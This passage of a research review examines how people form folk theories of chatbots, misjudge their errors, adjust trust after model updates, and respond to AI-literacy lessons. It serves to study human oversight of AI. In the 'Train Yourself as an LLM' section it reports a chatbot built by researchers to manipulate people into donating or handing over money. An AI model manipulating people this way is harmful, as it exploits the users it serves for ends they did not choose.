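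The bizarre mistakes reduced trust 75% more than the understandable ones. Afterwards, 39% of parents who saw bizarre mistakes chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw understandable ones. Very few went on to use Dewey, about 6 from the first group and 15 from the second. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so parents who saw the bizarre mistakes may have given up a good source because of them. But bizarre mistakes are also easy to spot, so a parent who asks how to fit a car seat is in more danger from a plausible wrong answer than from a recommendation for baby food.

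### From one answer to the next

People also have to decide how much one answer from a language model tells them about the next. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from arithmetic to law.

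For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. They seemed to regard only some skills as related. A wrong answer to a chemistry question was likely to lower their expectations for one about metabolism, while a right answer about a television comedy did not affect their expectations for arithmetic. A program trained on the survey predicted that people would change their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

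This way of generalising can make a stronger model more harmful. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user has 100 questions of each of the three types. The user correctly limits the first model to arithmetic and gets 100 right answers. Impressed by the second model, the user gives it all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the user was better off with the weaker model.

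The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models by comparing the models' answers with people's estimated beliefs about them. When right and wrong answers counted equally, people's beliefs fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as they might for someone who needs to be 99% sure before relying on a model, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest, at 0.392. Because GPT-4 gave more right answers, people expected more of it, even on questions it would get wrong.

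The difference is small, however, and the score adjusts for the number of errors. It weights wrong answers so heavily that it mostly measures how much people doubt them. Suppose Alpaca were wrong on half of all questions and GPT-4 on a fifth. At these levels of doubt, people's misplaced confidence would be equivalent to fully believing about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions from Alpaca and 12 from GPT-4. The actual comparison therefore suggests that people were no better at suspecting the stronger model's remaining errors, but it leaves open whether that model would do more damage overall. The beliefs also came from the trained program, since the survey did not name any particular model.

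### Tests from 2026

Recent models still fail at some things that people find easy. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 visual problems, while GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of them and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Someone who assumed that problems easy for people would also be easy for these models would have greatly overestimated their scores.

But what humans find difficult is sometimes a good guide to where models will fail. *SciPredict* (2026) asked language models to predict the results of scientific experiments, and the models did worse on the ones that human experts rated as harder to predict. The experts' ratings were a better guide to the models' accuracy than the models' own confidence was. Assuming that models fail where humans would is therefore useful for some tasks, even though it is wrong as a general theory, but it is hard to know which tasks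 those are.

It is also unclear how strongly people penalize an AI tool for easy mistakes when money is at stake. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five diagrams, which were either the simplest or the most complicated of the ten. Participants then bid for chances to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents each time it drew the right diagram.

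People who had seen more errors bid less, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. But errors on simple diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on complicated ones (23 cents versus 25). Anthis and colleagues suggest that what matters is whether users can see a clear pattern in the errors, even one unlike a human's. The pattern was clear in this experiment because the failures were all at one end of the scale, whereas Dewey's users had no such pattern to learn.

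The bids also changed surprisingly little. If participants had expected the same error rates to continue, and had not minded the risk, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. They had to write the instructions for the tool themselves, and perhaps they doubted their ability to do so.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) also found that people were slow to learn from errors. In the experiment, 240 participants used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures, and its accuracy differed by task. They changed their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as the evidence warranted. For example, suppose someone believes a chatbot is right 80% of the time and gives that belief as much weight as ten observed answers. If the chatbot then gets four out of ten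 answers right, the belief should fall to 60%. With half the proper adjustment, it would fall only to 70%.

Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Someone who finished the grammar task with a belief 20 points higher than another person's began travel planning with one 6 to 8 points higher. Biswas and colleagues compare this with a rational user who would start afresh each time. That standard seems too strict, because the same language model does all the tasks and skill at one may be evidence of skill at another. But *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to go together even after they had seen otherwise.

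In both of these 2026 experiments, the researchers controlled when the AI would be wrong. The results show how people react to a pattern of errors, but not how well people can predict the mistakes current chatbots make on their own.

### Intelligence, consciousness and advice

If people judge a chatbot as they would a person, their trust in it might depend on how much of a mind they think it has. In the experiment by Colombatto and colleagues described earlier, people who rated ChatGPT's intelligence highly took its advice more often, but those who thought it more conscious did not.

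Participants chose which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice, and could then change their own. The advice actually came from earlier human participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants themselves. When it disagreed with them, they switched 58% of the time. Participants who thought ChatGPT more capable of emotions switched slightly less often. Those who thought it more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they did not follow its advice more often.

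There is no evidence that believing ChatGPT was intelligent helped people rely on its advice at the right times. Participants' accuracy stayed at about 63% after they switched answers. Those who happened to receive better advice were no more willing to follow it, and willingness did not fall in the second half of the task despite the many wrong answers. However, the task was short, and its design was not suited to detecting learning.

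People may also perceive certainty that isn't there. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments in which participants watched a person and a machine make choices, such as which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern. Participants consistently thought the machine was more confident, even though the two were equally accurate and equally fast. The difference was smaller when the task was to recognise emotions. In the last experiment, Colombatto and Fleming manipulated participants' beliefs about the agents' abilities and found that these beliefs were a source of the illusion. Someone who already thinks that chatbots are accurate may therefore read an answer as confident and take that confidence as further evidence that the answer is right.

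### Systems that people predict well

People sometimes predict better than this. In Popowski and colleagues' study of social media feeds, participants predicted 85% of the rankings correctly when the algorithm used a single, familiar concept, such as the number of likes, and applied it much as people do. When any of these conditions was not met, they predicted 54% correctly.

Only 11% of participants worked out the ranking rule exactly or closely, but some others did well with a wrong one. One woman put the post with fewer words first and was right 87% of the time, because shorter posts happened to score higher on the algorithm's actual formula, which used likes, retweets and views. Others thought a ranking by likes also counted replies or retweets, but their mistake made no difference because the most liked posts also had the most of both. Such luck was uncommon, and people whose theory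 was completely wrong averaged 55%, barely better than guessing.

These results are hard to apply to chatbots because predicting what a system will do is different from predicting when it will be wrong. If a chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly, someone who always predicts a correct answer will be right 90% of the time and seem to understand the system very well. But like Nadia, that person cannot tell which answers to check. Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that predicting errors often requires some knowledge of what happens inside a system.

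The same conditions suggest which errors users could learn to expect. The rule "it gets sums with long numbers wrong" is a single, familiar idea that two people would apply in much the same way. If a chatbot's errors followed that rule, most users could learn it. If the errors instead depended on an obscure combination of wording, subject and random sampling, users would probably invent a simpler rule that predicted errors little better than chance.

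### Would a clever stranger be a better model?

A user might try to improve their judgment by adopting a theory they know to be false, such as that the chatbot is a clever stranger. This helps in some ways, because people do not usually follow a stranger's medical advice without checking it, or assume that the stranger knows about their allergies.

But a clever stranger is still a person, so if they solve a difficult equation, we expect them to be able to count, and if they give a long, detailed explanation, we assume they know the subject. These inferences misled people about language models, so the theory would probably make users more cautious in general without helping them find the errors.

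A false theory can improve calibration more easily than discrimination. Someone who believes that a careless clerk writes a third of a chatbot's answers will be well calibrated if the chatbot happens to be right two thirds of the time, but will not know which third to check. To improve discrimination, the theory's predictions have to be linked to the actual errors, as the number of words was linked to the ranking of posts. Someone who imagines that the chatbot looks up its answers in a library with few books about small places would check an answer about a village museum more carefully than one about the Louvre. If the chatbot does make more mistakes about obscure subjects, this false theory will help.

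None of these experiments tested the clever stranger or the library. The closest evidence comes from Dreyfuss and Raux, who varied how human an AI appeared. Participants repeatedly gave maths problems to either a human or the AI and saw the result. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while the humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. At the end, participants chose a human or the AI for ten easy and ten hard problems.

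The best choice was to use humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones, which would solve 14.4 of the 20 on average. Using the AI for everything would solve 13.2, and using humans for everything would solve 10.1. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55% of participants made the best choice and 34% used the AI for everything. When the researchers described it as a "black box", 73% made the best choice and 15% used it for everything. The size of this effect is uncertain because there were only 117 participants, but it suggests that having no theory of the AI's abilities can be better than thinking of it as a person, at least for people who see the result of every attempt, which chatbot users often don't.

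### When the model changes

A rule that a user has learned from experience can stop working when the company updates the model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) explains that people gradually learn when to trust an AI they work with, and argues that updates should stay compatible with what they have learned. Otherwise, an update can cause problems even if it makes the AI more accurate.

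Suppose a chatbot answers 80 questions about history correctly and gets 20 about tax wrong. Its user has learned to check only the tax answers, so no errors get through. An updated version gets all the tax questions right but ten of the history questions wrong. Its accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%, but the user still checks only the tax answers, which wastes time and misses all ten errors.

Real updates do involve such exchanges. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested how well models judged whether documents were relevant to a search, and found that newer versions lost some of the abilities of older ones. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) examined how well versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 met various requirements, and found that an update made the results worse in 22.9% of cases. Large losses were almost twice as common when the prompt left the requirement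 unstated. After one minor update, for example, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim unless the prompt asked for it. Users are most exposed to such changes when they rely on behavior they have never had to ask for.

Users may adapt if they know they have a new model. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) analysed the chat logs of 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their phrasing had settled with the old model but began to vary again after the switch, much as it does when people first start using a chatbot. But these people had chosen the new model, and someone whose chatbot changes without notice has no reason to start experimenting. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse.

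According to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), people working with an updated system do worse at first, then recover as they learn its new behaviour. The more they relied on the old version, the more an unexplained change can mislead them. If they revise their beliefs half as fast as they should, they may still be learning when the next update arrives.

Knowing why a rule worked can help a user notice when it no longer does. Two people might have learned not to ask a chatbot about this week's news, one because its answers had often been wrong and the other because it could not search the web. When the company adds a search tool and links appear under the answers, the second person has a reason to try again and knows to open the links.

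## Correcting folk theories and what it changes

If a false theory about chatbots leads people to test the wrong things or check the wrong answers, teaching them a better theory should help. Researchers have studied lessons lasting from a few minutes to 20 hours. They usually find it easy to show that people learned something, but harder to show that those people then made better decisions.

### Teaching people how a music recommender works

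In an early experiment, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (*Tell Me More?*, 2012) gave 62 people AuPair, an internet radio service that chose songs for them and was much simpler than a chatbot. Users could correct its choices by rating songs, asking for something more energetic, or describing music it should prefer or avoid.

All participants had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. Thirty of them spent another 15 minutes learning how AuPair worked, including how it used the words in artists' descriptions to identify similar artists. Someone who knows this can work out that an unusual word such as "Merseybeat" will steer the service better than a common one such as "oldies". All participants then used AuPair at home for five days.

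To measure understanding, the researchers asked participants which of four actions would best achieve a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles. The people who had the extra lesson did better, immediately and five days later. Using the service did not noticeably improve either group's understanding, but it made the people without the lesson more confident in theirs. Their average confidence rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, about the same as the taught group's 5.3.

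The lesson did not make people significantly more satisfied with the music. People whose understanding improved most over the five days were more likely to say that correcting AuPair had been worth the effort, but this improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in answers. They also spent less time on the service. Kulesza and colleagues interpret this as efficiency, but the measure included listening time, so these people may simply have listened less.

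Users' satisfaction is also a poor guide to how well they corrected the service. AuPair's library had songs by only about 5,300 artists, so someone could give it perfect instructions and still not hear the music they wanted. With a chatbot, researchers can often check whether an answer is right instead of relying on satisfaction.

The lesson may also have made people more confident in using computers. Confidence rose for 22 of the 30 people who had the lesson and for 16 of the 32 who did not. A gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. A real effect could matter for oversight, because people who doubt their own ability may blame themselves when a system fails.

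### Machines, tools and companions

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether short videos could change people's beliefs about language models. In their first study, in November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of three videos or none.

The videos lasted less than five minutes and shared a narrator and much of their content. Each also had a part based on one of Dennett's three stances. The machine video explained that language models generate text by predicting the next word. The tool video listed uses and gave advice on writing prompts. In the companion video, the narrator compared talking to a language model with talking to a caring friend.

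Participants then rated how far language models had each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Capacities | Average after the companion video | Average in the other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as remembering and reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, a group that included having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The difference in ratings among people who watched the companion video remained when the researchers left out the five capacities it mentioned, so these viewers were not just repeating what they had heard. The machine and tool videos did not reliably change the ratings. People already rated language models below 2 out of 7 on emotional capacities, which left little room for those ratings to fall.

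Taken together, the three videos made people more confident in their ratings (an average confidence of 4.95, against 4.47 among people who watched nothing). A short lesson can therefore make people surer of a belief without making it more accurate. The companion video did not increase trust in a language model's output, and people who watched it trusted the output less than people who watched the tool video (4.31 against 4.77).

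### Following answers that contradict themselves

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to a new sample and tested whether they affected people's behavior. The 604 participants used language models no more than once or twice a week. Some again watched no video. The companion video again raised participants' ratings of mental capacities.

Participants also answered eight obscure questions with two possible answers, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. For each question, they saw an answer from an invented system called Theta. The researchers made half of Theta's answers wrong, and made half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contradict themselves. One answer said that people could dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that the government had completely banned diving there, then that tour companies took divers to see it.

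Overall reliance barely differed between the groups. Participants agreed with Theta 74% of the time after the tool video, 75% after the machine video, 76% after no video and 77% after the companion video. Agreement also did not reliably depend on whether Theta was right, which is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen questions few people could answer.

Contradictions lowered agreement, from 85% of the consistent answers to 62% of the inconsistent ones. In a follow-up analysis of whether this drop depended on the video, people who had watched the machine video agreed with only 57% of the inconsistent answers. Chen and colleagues had found no overall effect of the videos, so this result needs repeating, although their planned statistical model did allow for it.

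The machine video may have made people more alert to contradictions, but this could not make them more accurate in this task because half of the inconsistent answers were right. Someone who rejected them all would be right as often as someone who accepted them all. Participants' accuracy was about 45% whether or not Theta contradicted itself. If a real chatbot contradicts itself more often when it is wrong, noticing contradictions would help people decide what to check.

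The task also left out much of what people can do with a chatbot. Theta gave no sources and could not reply to questions. When participants could write a follow-up question they would have liked to ask, they did so for 43% of the inconsistent answers and 22% of the consistent ones. A real chatbot's reply might have changed their minds. Nothing important depended on participants' answers, and the task did not measure whether they would report a fault.

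Beliefs may still matter for reliance, even though the videos had only a small effect on it. People who gave language models higher ratings for cognitive capacities agreed with Theta more often. If those beliefs caused the difference, a rise of half a point, about what the companion video produced in the first study, would increase agreement only from 75% to just under 77%. The experiment could easily miss an effect of that size.

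Using Theta also seems to have changed some people's beliefs. Among those who had watched the companion video, the average cognitive rating was 5.83 if they gave it before the questions and 5.41 if afterwards. The tool group showed a similar drop. Perhaps seeing a system contradict itself corrected an impression the video had created.

### Does knowing more about AI help?

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports a series of studies in which people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it. For example, students with lower AI literacy were more willing to use it for their assignments. People often assume the opposite. When the researchers asked 36 senior executives at an insurance company, all of them said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

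Most of these studies tested what people knew rather than asking them to rate their own knowledge. Tully and colleagues argue that people who know less about AI are more likely to see it as magical when it does something that seems to require human qualities, such as judging whether a joke is funny. When the task did not seem to require such qualities, people who knew more were more willing to use AI.

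Being willing to use AI is different from trusting it too much. People with lower AI literacy generally thought AI was less capable and less ethical, and feared it more, yet they still wanted to use it. These studies do not show that such people miss more errors, but they suggest that lessons about AI could lead some people to use chatbots less and so come across fewer faults by accident.

People who know more about AI can also be overconfident. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues studied how well people judged their own performance when using ChatGPT. Users generally overestimated their performance, and the more AI-literate ones did so by more, according to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*. Confidence in one's own work is different from trust in each answer, but someone who is too sure of a finished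 piece of work has less reason to check the answers that went into it.

People's estimates of their own AI knowledge may also be a poor measure of their skill. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found no correlation between computer science students' self-reported AI literacy and how they relied on AI advice. Its explanation is that students may feel knowledgeable but be unable to recognise unreliable answers.

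Even long training does not make people immune to bad AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. They worked on six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, whose advice contained deliberate errors for one group but not the other. The doctors who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial did not include untrained doctors, so the training may still have reduced the harm.

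### Lessons that researchers tested on behaviour

Researchers need to compare people who had a lesson with people who did not to find out what it changes. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly gave Estonian secondary school students one of two texts. The longer one explained that ChatGPT predicts the next token, described its limitations and gave advice on using it. The students then saw ChatGPT's solutions to eight maths puzzles, four right and four wrong, and decided whether to use each one.

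| | Students with the longer text (19) | Students with the shorter text (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Used a wrong solution | 49% | 56% |
| Used a right solution | 63% | 81% |
| Made the right choice about using it | 57% | 62% |

Students used fewer solutions of both kinds, but only the drop in the use of right ones was statistically significant. The longer text therefore seems to have made students more suspicious of ChatGPT in general without helping them tell which solutions were wrong. With only 36 students, the size of these effects is very uncertain. Puppart and Aru also excluded five people who had skimmed the longer text in under 30 seconds, which may have left more careful students in that group.

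A longer lesson that included practice had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. Some had attended a two-hour workshop that explained how language models work and why they fail. They had also practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, judging the answer and improving the prompt.

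Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem but left important information out of half of the prompts. Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of these incomplete prompts, while the other pupils accepted 66.7%. When workshop pupils accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

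Their final answers were only slightly better, averaging 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3. The school assigned whole classes to the workshop, so the groups may have differed from the start. Clerc and colleagues also cannot separate the effect of learning how language models work from that of practice. But practice is a plausible reason for the better results, because it gave pupils something to do when an answer seemed inadequate.

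A third experiment tested whether a lesson protects people from persuasion. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, had some participants play the part of a language model in training by predicting words, imitating example answers and choosing between replies according to a reward. The others watched a video about the history of AI. All 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that tried to get them to donate to a charity, give it money for no stated reason, or book a featured hotel.

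Across the three situations, the role-play reduced the chatbot's odds of success by 42%. A chatbot that would otherwise have persuaded half of the people would persuade about 37% after the role-play. Fewer people donated to the charity too, so the resistance extended beyond bad requests. The role-play also included examples of manipulation, so Fan and colleagues cannot show that learning about training made the difference.

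None of these experiments measured whether people reported more faults. The teenagers' workshop on bias came closer, but it mostly taught them which harms to look for.

### Changing the task instead

Another approach is to make faults easier to see without trying to change people's beliefs. In a small study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people used ChatGPT to answer factual questions. They agreed with its first answer in 33 of 34 cases when it was right and in 9 of 13 when it was wrong. ChatGPT sometimes changed its answer during a conversation, so asking again would have exposed some of its errors.

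A product could do this for its users. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions that each have two possible answers. It always gets 70 right, always gets 10 wrong, and answers the other 20 at random. A single set of replies will contain about 20 errors, and nothing will show which replies are wrong.

If the product generates five replies to each question, the replies will disagree on about 19 questions. Someone who checks those 19 will catch about 9 of the 20 errors in the first set of replies, whereas someone who checks 19 questions chosen at random will catch about 4. Users can benefit from this without knowing anything about sampling. But the replies will never disagree on the 10 questions that the chatbot always gets wrong. When all five replies agree, they will still be wrong about 13% of the time, so a user who takes agreement as proof of correctness has formed a new false theory.

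Other product changes may help in similar ways. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews earlier research in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while sources helped people accept right ones and reject wrong ones. Expressing uncertainty can also reduce reliance on wrong answers, depending on the wording.

| What the user needs to do | What a lesson could teach | What the product could do | What could still mislead the user |
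|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a test | Replies vary because of random sampling | Suggest asking again, or show several replies | Every reply may contain the same error |
| Look for unequal treatment | Bias may show only across many replies | Show replies for two groups side by side | A chance difference can look like bias |
| Find the source of a personal remark | It may come from stored memory | Name the saved note beside the reply | The product may not list every source |

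The website that showed students two sets of generated pictures used the second method. Organisers who assign testers different areas also change the search without correcting anyone's theory. These methods can reach people who would never attend a lesson, and users don't have to remember anything. But a company or organiser has to provide them, and they help only with faults that somebody anticipated. Showing five replies also costs more than showing one, and users may stop reading them.

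People can use what they learn in a lesson with any chatbot, including one whose maker has added no such features. It may also help them with a fault that the designers did not foresee. Someone who knows about stored memory can suspect it even when nothing on the screen indicates it. But people have to get the lesson first, and then remember it while they are busy with something else.

A product could also combine the two approaches by showing two replies that disagree and explaining then that replies vary, when the user has a reason to care. Kulesza and colleagues suggested giving explanations during use, although they tested only a lesson given beforehand.

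No experiment described here compared teaching with a change to the task. Researchers could do so by planting faults and giving one group of testers a lesson, another a side-by-side display, a third both and a fourth neither. They would then count reports and false alarms as well as the faults found.

### When a true slogan misleads

The shortest way to correct the belief that chatbots look up their answers is to say that a chatbot "only predicts words". This can teach people that a fluent answer may be false, but it leaves out what the rest of the product does, as does the "just autocomplete" theory on Lin's list of misconceptions.

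The machine video in the experiments by Chen and colleagues came close to teaching this slogan. It explained word prediction and random sampling well but did not mention web search or stored memory. A viewer would understand why a chatbot answers the same question differently on two days, but the video would not help them explain why it brought up a conversation from last month.

The slogan can also make people too ready to excuse faults. A man who finds that a chatbot has invented a court case may not report it because he thinks this is simply what word prediction does. The same explanation applies equally to a wrong dose of medicine or a correct train time, so it doesn't help him decide which answers to check.

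Some people may also give up uses that work well. After Fan and colleagues' role-play, 44% of participants who commented named finding information as a suitable use of AI, compared with 51% of those who had watched the history video. The difference is small and may be due to chance. Such caution is sensible when a chatbot relies only on what it learned in training, but less so when it has searched the web and provides links the user can open.

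A slightly longer sentence avoids some of these problems: "The model predicts words from whatever text the product gives it." This prompts the user to ask what that text contained, which might be a web page, a saved note or only the question. It also suggests a test, which is to ask again in a new chat with memory switched off and see whether the answer changes.

Even this sentence leaves out fine-tuning and the actions the harness carries out. A lesson about a particular product should also give a date, because a true statement can become false. For example, "ChatGPT forgets everything between chats" became false when OpenAI introduced saved memories.
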